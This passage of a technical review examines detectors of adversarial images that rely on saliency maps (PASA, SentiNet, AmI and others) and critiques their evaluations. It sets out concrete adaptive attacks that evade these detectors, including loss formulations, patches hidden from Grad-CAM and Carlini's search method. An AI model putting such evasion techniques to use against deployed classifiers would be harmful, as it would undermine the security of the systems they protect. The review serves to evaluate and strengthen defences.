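PASA also does badly when the attack limits the total change. Its AUC was 0.59 against PGD with an $L_2$ limit on CIFAR-10. Those perturbations had an average $L_2$ size of 0.25, compared with 1.46 for the mildest $L_\infty$ version. Bhusal and colleagues suggest that integrated gradients may not be sensitive to such small changes.

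Like the test of ML-LOO, this test excluded clean images that the classifier gets wrong. The CIFAR-100 network gets over a third of clean images wrong.

PASA has to compute two integrated-gradients maps and takes 0.016 seconds per image. A baseline that uses the IQR of only one such map took 0.054 seconds, so either the implementations differed a lot or the table of timings contains an error. Three detectors that don't use attribution maps took between 0.0007 and 0.0085 seconds.

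### Which images are more sensitive to noise?

Earlier detectors were based on the assumption that adversarial images are less stable than clean ones. *The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) argues that noise partly undoes an adversarial perturbation, so the class scores move back towards the true class, while those of a clean image stay stable. The detector in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2019) likewise rejects an image if noise changes its class probabilities too much.

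Bhusal and colleagues found this pattern on MNIST but the opposite on CIFAR-10, where the class scores and maps of clean images changed more than those of adversarial images. They report similar behaviour on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They argue that this is because clean photographs lie close to decision boundaries, so noise easily disturbs them, while adversarial photographs lie outside the region covered by the training data, where further noise makes little difference. As evidence, they show two-dimensional projections of the network's features, in which adversarial MNIST digits mix with the clean ones but adversarial CIFAR-10 images mostly don't.

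That may be part of the answer, but the noise on CIFAR-10 was also 30 times stronger than on the other dataset. Heavy noise can disrupt the classification of almost any image if the network never saw such noise in training. Testing both datasets at the same range of noise levels would help separate the two explanations.

Earlier measurements support the idea that the noise level matters. *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (2015) added Gaussian noise to clean and adversarial images from MNIST and ImageNet and recorded how often their labels stayed the same. Clean images were very robust to the noise, and some adversarial images kept their wrong labels until the noise was considerably stronger than the perturbation that had created them. Weak noise may therefore leave the labels of both kinds of image unchanged.

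The attack matters too, because it determines how far the image lies from a boundary. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) finds that the boundary near an image closely resembles a flat surface. If it were exactly flat and lay at $L_2$ distance $d$, Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ per pixel value would carry the image across it with probability

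$$P(\text{label changes}) = \Phi(-d/\sigma)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose that $\sigma = 0.15$ and a clean image is 0.3 from the boundary, about the distance that the Carlini-Wagner attack had to cover in ML-LOO's CIFAR-10 experiment. Noise changes its label 2.3% of the time. An adversarial image only 0.01 past the boundary loses its label 47% of the time, while one that a strong attack has pushed 1.0 past it almost never does. So one adversarial image is less stable than the clean one and the other is more stable, even with the same network and the same noise.

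The direction can also depend on whether the detector measures class scores or probabilities. In this invented two-class example, the lead is the originally predicted class's score minus the other class's score, so it turns negative if the label changes.

| Image | Lead before noise | Lead after noise | Change in lead | Change in probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 10 | 4 | 6 | 0.02 |
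| Adversarial, just past the boundary | 0.4 | -3 | 3.4 | 0.55 |
| Adversarial, far past the boundary | 60 | 30 | 30 | 0.00 |

The image just past the boundary has the most stable scores of the three, and the image far past it has the least stable. The order is reversed for probabilities, because the softmax makes changes in scores affect the probabilities less for images the model classifies confidently.

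The CIFAR-10 results for ResNet fit this pattern. The next table shows the AUC for each PASA measurement alone and for Yu and colleagues' probability test, which Bhusal and colleagues ran as a baseline.

| Attack | Change in scores | Change in map | Change in probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM, 8/255 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| PGD, 8/255 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.14 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.82 |

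An AUC of 0.13 means that the measurement separates the images well but in the wrong direction, since reversing the rule would give 0.87. If small changes count as suspicious in the first column, as the finding for CIFAR-10 requires, then PGD images have less stable scores than clean images. If large changes count as suspicious in the last column, as Yu and colleagues intended, then PGD images have more stable probabilities than clean images. *PASA* describes the probability rule as rejecting images that change too little, but the original rule fits the figures better. The PGD row also contradicts the claim that the map changes in proportion to the scores, because the two measurements give nearly opposite results.

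Attack strength can also reverse the direction. On ImageNet with ResNet, the probability test's AUC against PGD fell from 0.57 at a budget of 8/255 to 0.27, 0.05 and finally 0.02 as the budget grew to 64/255. Stronger attacks made the adversarial images so stable that the detector ranked nearly all of them as less suspicious than clean ones.

### What this means for a fixed threshold

A one-sided threshold works only if adversarial images fall on the side it rejects, and the operator can't determine that from clean images alone. Suppose the measurement is normally distributed and an attack shifts it by two standard deviations. A threshold that rejects the top 5% of clean images catches 64% of the attacks if the shift is upwards, but only about 0.01% if it is downwards.

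An operator could instead reject the top and bottom 2.5% of clean images. This catches 52% of the attacks whichever way they shift the measurement, so covering both directions loses relatively few detections. PASA might do something similar, but Bhusal and colleagues don't explain how they combine the two measurements into the single score that an AUC requires. On ImageNet with ResNet at 64/255, the map measurement alone has an AUC of 0.93 for FGSM and 0.19 for PGD, yet the combined score has AUCs of 0.95 and 0.97. A single weighted sum of the two measurements is unlikely to do so well on both attacks, so the rule was probably either more complicated or different for each attack.

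Yu and colleagues use two tests. They reject an image if adding noise changes the classifier's probabilities too much, or if a gradient attack needs too many steps to change the image's label. An attacker who makes an image resistant to noise tends to push it deep into the wrong class, where the second test can catch it. When the attacker knew about both tests, they caught 49% of adversarial ImageNet images at a false positive rate of 20%.

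But an attacker may still get past a detector with thresholds on both sides of the clean range. If a weak attack puts the measurement on one side and a strong one puts it on the other, the attacker can look for a strength in between. Tramèr and colleagues point out in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that standard attacks produce images that are unusually close to a decision boundary or classified with unusually high confidence, but an adaptive attack can match clean images on both counts. They broke thirteen defences, including the detector that Yu and colleagues built.

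### How strong was PASA's adaptive test?

Bhusal and colleagues did test PASA against an attacker who knows how it works. They used PGD with a budget of 0.1 on CIFAR-10 with ResNet and added two terms to the loss:

$$\min_{x'} \; L_{\text{label}}(x') + c\,\|\phi(x') - \phi(x)\|_2 + \|Z(x') - Z(x)\|_2$$

The first term of the loss makes the label wrong, the second pulls the saliency map towards that of the clean original, and the third pulls the class scores towards the original's. Searching with the full loss from the start was inefficient, so they first ran ordinary PGD and then switched to the full loss. They generated 1,000 images with each version of the attack.

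| Attack | PASA's AUC | Average $L_2$ change | Seconds per image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary PGD | 0.98 | 2.6 | 0.065 |
| Matching the map | 0.75 | 2.8 | 26 |
| Matching the scores | 0.76 | 2.7 | 0.32 |
| Matching both | 0.69 | 2.7 | 28 |

All four versions fooled the classifier every time. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that PASA remains competitive even against this attacker, but an AUC of 0.69 is already poor. If the detector's scores are normally distributed with equal spreads, that AUC corresponds to catching about 17% of attacks at a 5% false positive rate. The extra time is not much of an obstacle either, since an attacker who needs only one image can wait 28 seconds.

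The attacker's loss also leaves out what PASA measures, which is how much the scores and the map change under noise. The loss instead rewards matching the original image's scores and map, which the detector doesn't have. A close match doesn't guarantee that an image will respond to noise as a clean one would, and an image could respond that way without matching at all.

Matching the original also works against the attack. The original's scores favour the true class, so the third term pulls the image towards the correct label while the first pushes it away. The map term probably creates a similar conflict. The overlap between the adversarial and original maps reached only 43%, which Bhusal and colleagues take as a sign that evasion is difficult. The low overlap shows that imitating the original is difficult, but an attacker doesn't have to imitate it to evade the detector.

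They say they followed the score-matching attack of Tramèr and colleagues, but that attack copies the scores of a clean image from a different class, so matching them produces both the wrong label and normal-looking scores. Tramèr and colleagues used it on the detector from *The Odds are Odd*, with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The detector caught 17% of the images when it used a single source of noise. When the attack also averaged the loss over random noise, the detector caught none, and every image still fooled the classifier. *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019) independently bypassed the same detector with a very similar attack.

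A more direct attack on PASA would include the noise and aim for typical clean values $m_1$ and $m_2$ of the two measurements:

$$\min_{x'} \; L_{\text{label}}(x') + \mathbb{E}_\eta\big[a\,|\delta_1(x',\eta) - m_1| + b\,|\delta_2(x',\eta) - m_2|\big]$$

The attacker would estimate the average from several noise samples at each step. For the map term, the attacker would again need to smooth the ReLUs to get useful second derivatives. Bhusal and colleagues don't mention doing this, and if they didn't, their map-matching attack may have been weaker as a result. Nobody appears to have published the more direct attack, so it isn't known how far PASA's AUC would fall.

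The claim of competitive performance also rests on a comparison with four other detectors, whose AUCs on the same adversarial images ranged from 0.35 to 0.59. Two of the four did better on these images than on ordinary PGD images (0.54 versus 0.13, and 0.35 versus 0.14), although the paper states that all the detectors did considerably worse. No one designed an attack against those four detectors in this test, so the ranking can't show which of the five is hardest to evade.

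## Editing the image or the network and checking whether the label survives

PASA adds random noise to an image and measures the response. Several other detectors use the attribution map to decide what to change. They delete, emphasise or transplant whatever the map marks as important, then check the classifier's new label. Most reject the image if the label changes, so the size of the edit acts as the threshold. A larger edit changes more labels on both adversarial and clean images.

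To check whether such a detector needs its map, a researcher can compare it with an edit of similar size made without one.

### Masking the most important pixels

In *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Jha, Jha and colleagues (2019) compute integrated gradients for the predicted class and keep the pixels with positive scores. They replace the highest-scoring fraction of these with the reference value, such as black, and run the classifier again. They hypothesize that an attack that hardly alters the picture must make the wrong label depend on a few pixels, while a clean image contains more evidence for its label than the classifier needs.

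They want to know whether the label survives no matter which of the top pixels are masked. There are too many subsets to test, so they mask all of the top pixels at once, relying on a theorem that this will change the label if masking any subset does. The theorem assumes that masking positively scored pixels always weakens the prediction, which isn't always true of nonlinear classifiers. Suppose an image keeps its label as long as the score $1 - 2x_1 - 2x_2 + 5x_1x_2$ is above zero. At $(1, 1)$ the score is 2, and with a black reference, integrated gradients give each pixel 0.5. Masking both pixels leaves a score of 1, so the label survives, but masking either one alone gives -1, which changes the label. The single test can therefore miss an unstable label.

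The table shows how often masking changed the label. For clean images, this is the false positive rate.

| Images and share masked | Clean | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, top 20% | 19% | 72% | 68% | 67% | 53% |
| ImageNet, top 0.4% | 33% | 71–76% | 71% | 95% | 97% |

Clean labels survive masking more often than adversarial ones, but a detector that rejects a third of clean photographs is of little use to most operators. Even masking the top 0.1% of pixels changed 18% of clean ImageNet labels. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner images are the easiest to detect on ImageNet, probably because they lie close to a decision boundary. Jha and colleagues don't report masking the same number of randomly chosen pixels, which would have shown whether any disturbance works as well.

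The MNIST comparison may also be uneven. With a black reference, the black background of a clean digit scores zero, much as in ML-LOO's maps. FGSM and PGD brighten parts of that background, so many more pixels can score above zero. The top 20% of positively scored pixels can then include more pixels in the adversarial image than in the clean one, which makes the edit larger.

Jha and colleagues argue that an attacker would have to fool both the classifier and the attribution check, and that current attacks don't do this. But none of the attacks they tested was designed to fool both.

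### Overlaying the heat map

Dengpan Ye and colleagues make the opposite edit in *Detection Defense Against Adversarial Attacks with Saliency Map*. They compute a Grad-CAM map for the incoming image, blend a proportion $\theta$ of it into the image, and classify the result. On a clean picture of a dog, the map should highlight the dog, so blending it in should make the classifier more certain of its label. On an adversarial image, the map may highlight something else, and blending it in may change the label.

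The method combines the overlay with one of two edits. Colour reversal swaps the red and blue channels, and the zero-mean edit subtracts the average brightness. Both leave the outlines of objects intact but may disrupt a finely tuned perturbation. The next table shows the results for a VGG16 network on ImageNet. The false positive rate is calculated from the share of clean images that kept their label.

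| Edit | False positives | FGSM detected | Carlini-Wagner detected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heat map, $\theta = 0.1$ | 5.2% | 18.4% | 30.4% |
| Heat map, $\theta = 0.5$ | 30.5% | 68.4% | 76.8% |
| Colour reversal only | 5.2% | 70.7% | 53.6% |
| Colour reversal and heat map, $\theta = 0.1$ | 5.7% | 69.5% | 47.8% |
| Zero mean only | 6.3% | 82.8% | 63.8% |
| Zero mean and heat map, $\theta = 0.1$ | 6.3% | 82.8% | 69.6% |

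The rows without a heat map provide the baseline that the masking experiment lacked, and the heat map compares poorly with it. At the same false positive rate of 5.2%, swapping two colour channels catches nearly four times as many FGSM images as the heat map does. Adding the map to colour reversal makes detection slightly worse. Adding it to the zero-mean edit doesn't change detection of FGSM images, but raises detection of Carlini-Wagner images by about six percentage points. A stronger overlay catches more attacks but soon becomes unusable because it also changes the labels of too many clean images. With a ResNet50 and $\theta = 0.5$, the heat map alone changed the labels of 76% of clean images.

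Ye and colleagues think the detector needs the map for robustness, because an attacker who knew about the colour reversal could craft an image whose label survives it. They could be right, but they don't test such an attacker, and Grad-CAM is differentiable, so an attacker might be able to target the map too. They also ran the method on CIFAR-10 but left out the results, explaining that 32 by 32 pixel images give poor heat maps and that the dataset has too few classes.

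The comparison with feature squeezing, a detector that coarsens an image's colours and smooths it before checking the label, is inconclusive because the two methods weren't tested at the same false positive rate. Feature squeezing caught 91.5% of Carlini-Wagner images, far more than the best combination at $\theta = 0.1$, but only 50.6% of FGSM images. It also changed the labels of 21.4% of clean images.

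### Why a patch is easier to locate

An adversarial patch is a visible sticker that makes a classifier mislabel whatever scene contains it. The attacker can change the pixels inside the patch by any amount but can't change the rest of the picture. A typical patch of 64 by 64 pixels covers about 8% of a 224 by 224 photograph. Each value inside it can change by up to 1, which is 143 times the limit under a perturbation budget of 0.007.

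Integrated gradients show how much of the image contributes to a change in the class score. If the reference $x^0$ is the unpatched photograph, every pixel outside the patch has $x_i - x^0_i = 0$, so it scores exactly zero, and the scores inside the patch add up to the whole change. The same calculation can spread the change over all 150,528 input values when the attack is a faint perturbation instead of a patch.

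A detector doesn't have the unpatched photograph, but a map computed without it often still highlights the patch. Masking the top 0.4% of pixels, which missed over a quarter of PGD images in the experiment by Jha and colleagues, changed the label of 98.1% to 99.7% of images with a successful patch. They tested one patch for "banana", one for "toaster" and a smaller one for "baseball". The patches' success rates ranged from 347 of 1,000 photographs for the banana to 747 for the baseball. Among the banana and toaster patches, larger ones were harder to detect.

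Clean photographs can have concentrated maps too. According to the survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022), the genuine object sometimes lights up strongly. A detector that finds a bright region therefore still needs a way to tell whether it is a patch or part of a real object, such as a dog's face.

### SentiNet's transplant test

*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) solves this by pasting the suspicious region onto other pictures. Attackers usually design a patch to be universal, meaning it works on almost any scene. A good toaster patch will make the classifier output "toaster" nearly every time, whereas a dog's face pasted in the corner of a street photograph will rarely change the output to "dog".

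The test has four steps:

1. The detector cuts the picture into segments, classifies each one, and notes the two most confident classes other than the predicted one.
2. It computes Grad-CAM maps for the predicted class and for these two, and keeps the area where each map exceeds 15% of its maximum. Subtracting the other classes' areas from the predicted class's area removes genuine objects that the first map happens to cover.
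3. It pastes the remaining region onto 100 clean images and counts how many take on the suspicious label.
4. It pastes the same shape, filled with random noise, onto the same images and records the classifier's average confidence.

The fourth step controls for size. A large piece of an ordinary photograph can change another image's label by covering the object, but noise of the same shape would also disrupt the classifier. An adversarial patch changes many labels, but the classifier stays confident when noise replaces the patch. Chou and colleagues fit a curve to these two measurements for clean images and reject any image too far beyond it, so they need no examples of attacks.

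They also tested networks that an attacker had sabotaged in advance to respond to a chosen pattern, in one case a yellow flower on a stop sign.

| Attack | Detected | False positives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger pattern in a sabotaged face recogniser | 99.2% | 0.3% |
| Flower on road signs, sabotaged sign reader | 85.0% | 13.1% |
| Patch on ImageNet photographs | 98.5% | 4.8% |
| Two patches at once | 99.2% | 4.8% |
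| Printed patch on video | 93.7% | 9.8% |

The ImageNet patch covered about a quarter of each picture. The road-sign network has a coarser final grid, which Chou and colleagues think gives less precise masks. For the video test, they filmed a banana with and without a printed patch beside it. The method made errors on some single frames, but a majority vote over ten frames was always correct. The main drawback is speed, as each image takes about 2.5 seconds, mostly for the segmentation.

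The design assumes that Grad-CAM finds the patch and that the patch works on other pictures. Chou and colleagues concede that a patch made for one particular image might get past the transplant test. When they enlarged the patch beyond a size ratio of 0.35 and made it partly transparent, it escaped detection and still fooled the classifier 90% of the time.

Chou and colleagues tested whether a patch could evade Grad-CAM by training patches to fool the classifier and keep the heat map low at the same time. They made 40 patches for each of several balances between the two goals and tried each patch on 100 images. At the best balance, only about 10% of attempts achieved both goals. Hiding a patch made it less effective at fooling the classifier, and they conclude that Grad-CAM captures something a patch needs to succeed.

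### Patches that Grad-CAM does not highlight

That conclusion was too strong. In the same month, Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018), in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, published patches that fool the classifier most of the time while Grad-CAM looks elsewhere. They choose the patch $z$ to minimise

$$\ell(\tilde{x}; t) + \lambda \sum_{i \in \text{patch}} \hat{G}^t_i(\tilde{x})$$

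where $\tilde{x}$ is the photograph with the patch in one corner. The first term is low when the classifier gives the wrong label $t$. The second adds up the heat inside the patch, after dividing the Grad-CAM map by its total so that all the heat sums to 1.

The next table compares ordinary patches with hidden ones. The patch covers 8.2% of the picture, so a uniform saliency map would put 8.2% of its heat there.

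| Network | Heat in patch, ordinary | Heat in patch, hidden | Target label reached, ordinary | Target label reached, hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG19 | 76.3% | 6.8% | 99.98% | 77.9% |
| ResNet-34 | 61.9% | 8.2% | 100% | 90.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 71.3% | 5.3% | 99.9% | 93.6% |

The trade-off is much milder than in the SentiNet experiment, and it disappears if the attacker will accept any wrong label. In the untargeted test on VGG19, the heat in the patch fell from 50.9% to 2.6%, and fewer than 0.1% of images kept their original label at both levels.

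A likely explanation is that each cell of the last convolutional grid depends on a large part of the picture. A patch in one corner can therefore raise the activations of cells elsewhere, and Grad-CAM attributes the label to those cells. The patch still causes the error, because nothing else in the picture changed.

The two experiments may have had different results because Subramanya and colleagues optimised most of their patches for a single photograph and a fixed corner, while Chou and colleagues wanted patches that worked on any picture. But universal patches can be hidden too. Subramanya and colleagues made one patch for each of 20 classes and tested it on new images, using a network that its designers had trained specifically to produce accurate Grad-CAM maps. The heat inside the patch never exceeded 3.7%, and 19 of the 20 patches reached their target at least 84% of the time. The 10%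 success rate in the SentiNet paper therefore reflects that particular attack more than a limit on what attackers can do.

Nobody ran these patches through the full SentiNet procedure, so its detection rate against them is unknown. But if the mask leaves out the patch, the detector pastes only harmless background onto the test images, which doesn't reveal the attack. An unusually cold spot in the heat map might still reveal the patch. Subramanya and colleagues anticipated this and trained another version of the patch to even out the map. That version left 15% of the heat in the patch and produced the target label 83.5% of the time.

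Occlusion maps were harder to fool. On the specially trained network, a patch optimised against Grad-CAM still had 31.6% of the heat in an occlusion map, compared with 80.4% for an ordinary patch. This makes sense because an occlusion map is made by covering parts of the picture. Covering the whole patch removes the attacker's influence, so the original label should usually return unless the cover also hides the object. However, the detector has to try many positions and sizes for the cover.

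The later defence *Jujutsu* (2021) locates patches with saliency maps and then repairs the image. It reports catching over 97% of attacks with a false positive rate of 0.67%. *IAP* (2025) introduces nearly invisible patches and finds that in about 70% of cases the highest point of the Grad-CAM map lies outside the patch. These patches evaded six defences, including Jujutsu, at high rates, even though they were optimised against only the target classifier.

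SentiNet's fixed cut-off of 15% also looks fragile, since a slightly less salient patch may fall below it. *SpaNN* (2025) instead applies many cut-offs to the same map and examines how the resulting regions cluster. It reports at least 96.64% accuracy on image classification, whatever the number of patches. For systems that locate objects in a scene, *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) finds that attackers who know the defence can substantially bypass most defences. Among defences that find or outline the patch, the main exception relies on a large segmentation model that is difficult to attack with gradients.

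### Strengthening the neurons for eyes, noses and mouths

A detector can also edit the network. In *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018) propose a detector called AmI for VGG-Face, a network that recognises people from photographs. They reason that a correct identification should depend on features a person could name, such as the shape of a nose, while an adversarial one exploits neurons with no obvious meaning. AmI strengthens the neurons linked to nameable features, weakens the others, and rejects the image if the edited network identifies a different person than the original network did.

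To find neurons that respond to noses, Tao and colleagues first replace the nose in one face with other people's noses and keep the neurons whose activation changes by more than the median for their layer. Then they paste the original nose onto other faces and keep the neurons whose activation changes by no more than the median. They call the neurons that pass both tests witnesses. Using ten training images and a majority vote, they find fewer than 20 witnesses per layer for each of four features (left eye, right eye, nose and mouth), in layers of 64 to 4,096 neurons.

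AmI multiplies the activation $v$ of each witness by

$$\epsilon + 1 - e^{-(v - \min)/(\beta\sigma)}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the witnesses' activations in that layer and $\min$ is the minimum activation. Tao and colleagues set $\epsilon = 1.15$ and $\beta = 60$ using 100 clean images. A witness three standard deviations above the minimum then grows by 20%. With $\beta = 5$ it would grow by 60%, and the effect compounds from layer to layer. AmI also shrinks other neurons if they are more active than the average witness, by 3% for a neuron three standard deviations above that average. In the pooling layers, it trims the edges of their activation grids and stretches what remains back to full size.

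In tests with 100 adversarial images for each attack and target setting, AmI caught 94% of them on average and rejected 9.91% of clean images. Feature squeezing caught 55% and rejected 23.3% of clean images. The attacks included patches, printed spectacle frames, FGSM, BIM and three versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack.

The paper's breakdown raises some doubt about how much the facial features matter. Weakening the other neurons, including the trimming, detected 94% to 97% of patches on its own, while strengthening the witnesses alone detected 8% to 19%. Leaving out the witnesses for any one feature barely changed the detection rate for most attacks, though it roughly doubled or tripled the false positives. Tao and colleagues don't compare the witnesses with an equally large set of randomly chosen neurons, which would show whether the witnesses' link to noses and eyes makes any difference.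 They also don't test AmI against an attacker who knows about it.

### Carlini's attack

Carlini (2019) concludes in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* that AmI is not robust. The AmI paper did not state a perturbation budget, but when Carlini asked, its authors told him that they had meant an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.01. That is about a third of the usual limit, which should favour the defence.

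Carlini's attack ignores AmI while creating the image. He picks a wrong person at random and makes an adversarial image that the original network assigns to that person with high confidence. He then checks whether the edited network gives the same wrong answer. If it doesn't, he starts again with another wrong person. This succeeded for every photograph, after a median of 25 attempts. He therefore reports a detection rate of 0%, which is lower than AmI's false positive rate of 9.9%.

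The 0% applies to the images left at the end of the search. AmI rejected nearly all of the earlier attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a median of 25 attempts would imply a chance of about 2.7%, so AmI would have rejected about 97% of single attempts. That is compatible with the 94% that Tao and colleagues measured. The attack is oblivious in how it builds each image, but it uses AmI's output to decide when to stop.

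Whether this matters depends on the attacker's access to AmI. Someone with a copy can run all 25 attempts privately and submit only the one that works, so the detector provides no security against this attacker and only adds a little more work. Someone who can't run AmI has to submit the failures too. On the same assumption about independent attempts, a system that locks a user out after three rejections would stop about 92% of such attackers. However, AmI was public, and it was presented as evidence that adversarial images can be recognised. A search that uses no knowledge of how AmI works finds an undetected image for every photograph, which damages that claim. Carlini expects an attack aimed at AmI to be much more efficient.

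### The reply about hyperparameters

In *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023) criticise both sides. They ran the published AmI code with $\beta = 60$ and got much lower detection rates than the original paper. They could match its figures only by choosing a new $\beta$ for each kind of attack.

| Attack | Published | Rerun at $\beta = 60$ | $\beta$ that matches the published rate |
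| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patch, first and second target | 97%, 98% | 19%, 40% | 8, 8 |
| Glasses, first and second target | 85%, 85% | 36%, 44% | 19, 16.5 |
| FGSM | 91% | 66% | 12 |
| BIM | 90% | 61% | 14 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that Tao and colleagues obtained their figures by tuning $\beta$. The failure to reproduce the results at $\beta = 60$ is a serious problem for AmI. The matches found by adjusting $\beta$ for each attack are weaker evidence of how the original figures arose, because adjusting one number can easily produce almost any single rate. The patch results are more suggestive, because one value reproduces two rates. However the original figures arose, an operator can't tune $\beta$ to an unknown attack.

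They first object that Carlini judged AmI only on images that fool both networks in the same way, which are false negatives by definition. This is a fair reason not to read his 0% as an average over all attempts, but it doesn't undermine the attack, because an attacker wants to find a false negative for a given photograph. Carlini also reports how many attempts he needed, so he doesn't hide the ones that AmI caught.

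Second, they set $\beta$ to 5, and AmI then caught all four of the successful images they had generated with Carlini's code. But the search had selected those images because they got past AmI at $\beta = 60$. Testing the changed detector on them shows only that these four no longer work. A fair test would repeat the search at $\beta = 5$ and report how many clean images AmI rejects at that setting, but the 2023 paper does neither.

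The follow-up, *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (Ma and Ye, 2025), extends the same evaluation and does not change AmI's method, although its title suggests an improved detector. Its most useful addition is a count of every outcome for images made with Carlini's code.

| Original network | Edited network | AmI's verdict | $\beta = 60$ | $\beta = 5$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
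| Right | Right | Accepts, correctly | 4,241 | 437 |
| Right | Wrong | Rejects, false alarm | 10 | 4,948 |
| Wrong | Right | Rejects, correctly | 4 | 0 |
| Wrong | Same wrong answer | Accepts, missed attack | 3 | 0 |
| Wrong | Different wrong answer | Rejects, correctly | 6 | 1,320 |
| | | Total | 4,264 | 6,705 |

Ma and Ye emphasise that no attack got through at $\beta = 5$, but the table shows that AmI achieved this by rejecting almost every image. The edited network gave the right label for only 437 of 6,705 images, so it disagreed with the original network on nearly all of them. Of the 5,385 images that the original network labelled correctly, AmI rejected 4,948, or 92%. These images were failed attacks and not untouched photographs, so 92% isn't strictly a false positive rate for clean images, but there is little reason to expect AmI to reject far fewer ordinary photographs.

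The column for $\beta = 60$ is harder to interpret. Only 13 of the 4,264 images fooled the original network, and three of those got past AmI. At $\beta = 5$, 1,320 of 6,705 images fooled the original network, even though changing $\beta$ doesn't affect that network. Ma and Ye count only 4,264 of the 6,705 attacks at $\beta = 60$ as carried out successfully, but they don't explain why the attacks they left out included nearly all the images that fooled the network.

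Both papers also claim that AmI's performance depends on the operating system and the software framework. They base this on a handful of images per set-up. The four results the 2023 paper lists under Windows also appear in the 2025 paper, but under Linux. The two versions of VGG-Face might well behave differently, because their accuracies differ, but these data can't establish an effect of the operating system.

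Neither value of $\beta$ tested against Carlini's attack therefore makes AmI a useful detector. At the published setting, his search finds an undetected image for every photograph. At the other value, tested by Ma and Ye, AmI rejects nearly everything. A value in between might do better, but someone would have to choose it using only clean images and then run the search again.

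## Attacks that control the label and the map together

Carlini evaded AmI by trial and error, without trying to control anything the detector measures. An attacker can also target the attribution map directly. Detectors that use these maps rely on the assumption that an attacker who forces a wrong label can't also choose the map, at least with a small perturbation. Experiments since 2017 give good reason to doubt this, starting with attacks that changed only the map.

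### Changing the map while the label stays fixed

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, looked for a small change $\delta$ that alters an image's map as much as possible without altering its label:

$$\max_\delta \; D\big(\phi(x),\, \phi(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon, \;\; C(x+\delta) = C(x)$$

$D$ measures how much the two maps differ. One version of the attack lowers the scores of the pixels that originally ranked highest. Another moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and a third concentrates the scores in a region the attacker chooses.

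Ghorbani and colleagues tested gradient maps, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a method that compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference image. Their main experiment used SqueezeNet and 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs. They divided each map by its total so that an attack couldn't succeed just by scaling every score up or down. In their examples, the highest scores under all three methods moved to parts of the picture that a person would consider irrelevant.

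Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and pulled the map towards a target $h$ of their choice:

$$\min_{x'} \; \|\phi(x') - h\|^2 + \gamma\,\|F(x') - F(x)\|^2$$

The second term keeps all the class probabilities close to their original values, not just the label. In one example, the target was an image of a sentence saying that the explanation had been manipulated, and the sentence was legible in the finished map. In the main test, the targets were the maps of other randomly chosen photographs, so a picture of a dog might get the map of a cat. Dombrowski and colleagues tested 100 images for each of six attribution methods on a VGG-16 network. Every image kept its label, and the median change in the network's output was about 0.001. Three other networks gave comparable results. In their 2026 survey, Sarpong and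 Commey treat it as well documented that an attacker can produce arbitrary maps with a negligible effect on the prediction.

The classifier still labels these images correctly, so they are not adversarial images in the usual sense. They matter for detection because if the saliency map can change while the classifier's output stays the same, an attacker who has already caused a wrong label may be able to keep that label and make the map look normal.

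### Why a small change can transform the map

Dombrowski and colleagues explain the effect with geometry. The images that receive the same score for the predicted class form a surface, and the gradient map at each image is perpendicular to that surface. Moving along the surface does not change the score, and it changes the direction of the map only if the surface bends.

The surfaces of a linear classifier are flat, so no change to the image can alter its gradient map without changing the label. This is what happened with the two-pixel classifier earlier. On a circle of radius 0.1, by contrast, moving 0.1 along the edge turns the perpendicular by one radian, or 57 degrees. For smooth networks, Dombrowski and colleagues prove a general version:

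$$\|n(x') - n(x)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\; d(x, x')$$

Here $n(x)$ is the gradient map scaled to length 1, $d$ is the distance between the two images along the surface, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature nearby, which for a circle is 1 divided by the radius. A tiny change to the image can therefore change the map a lot only where the surface bends sharply. In a ReLU network, the surface consists of flat pieces that meet at creases. The gradient map is constant on each piece and jumps at the creases.

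### Second derivatives and ReLU networks

These creases make the map easy to change but hard to move toward a chosen target. Gradient descent needs second derivatives to determine how the map responds to the image, and on a flat piece these are zero. The term $\|\phi(x') - h\|^2$ then has a gradient of zero, however far the map is from its target. A joint attack on Zhang, Yang and colleagues' detector would face the same obstacle.

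To get round this, Ghorbani and colleagues and Dombrowski and colleagues both computed their attacks with the smooth softplus function in place of each ReLU:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big)$$

It looks like a ReLU with a rounded corner, and the corner gets sharper as $\beta$ grows. The table compares the slopes of the two functions for $\beta = 10$.

| Input to the neuron | Slope of ReLU | Slope of softplus |
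| --- | --- | --- |
| -0.10 | 0 | 0.27 |
| -0.05 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 0.73 |

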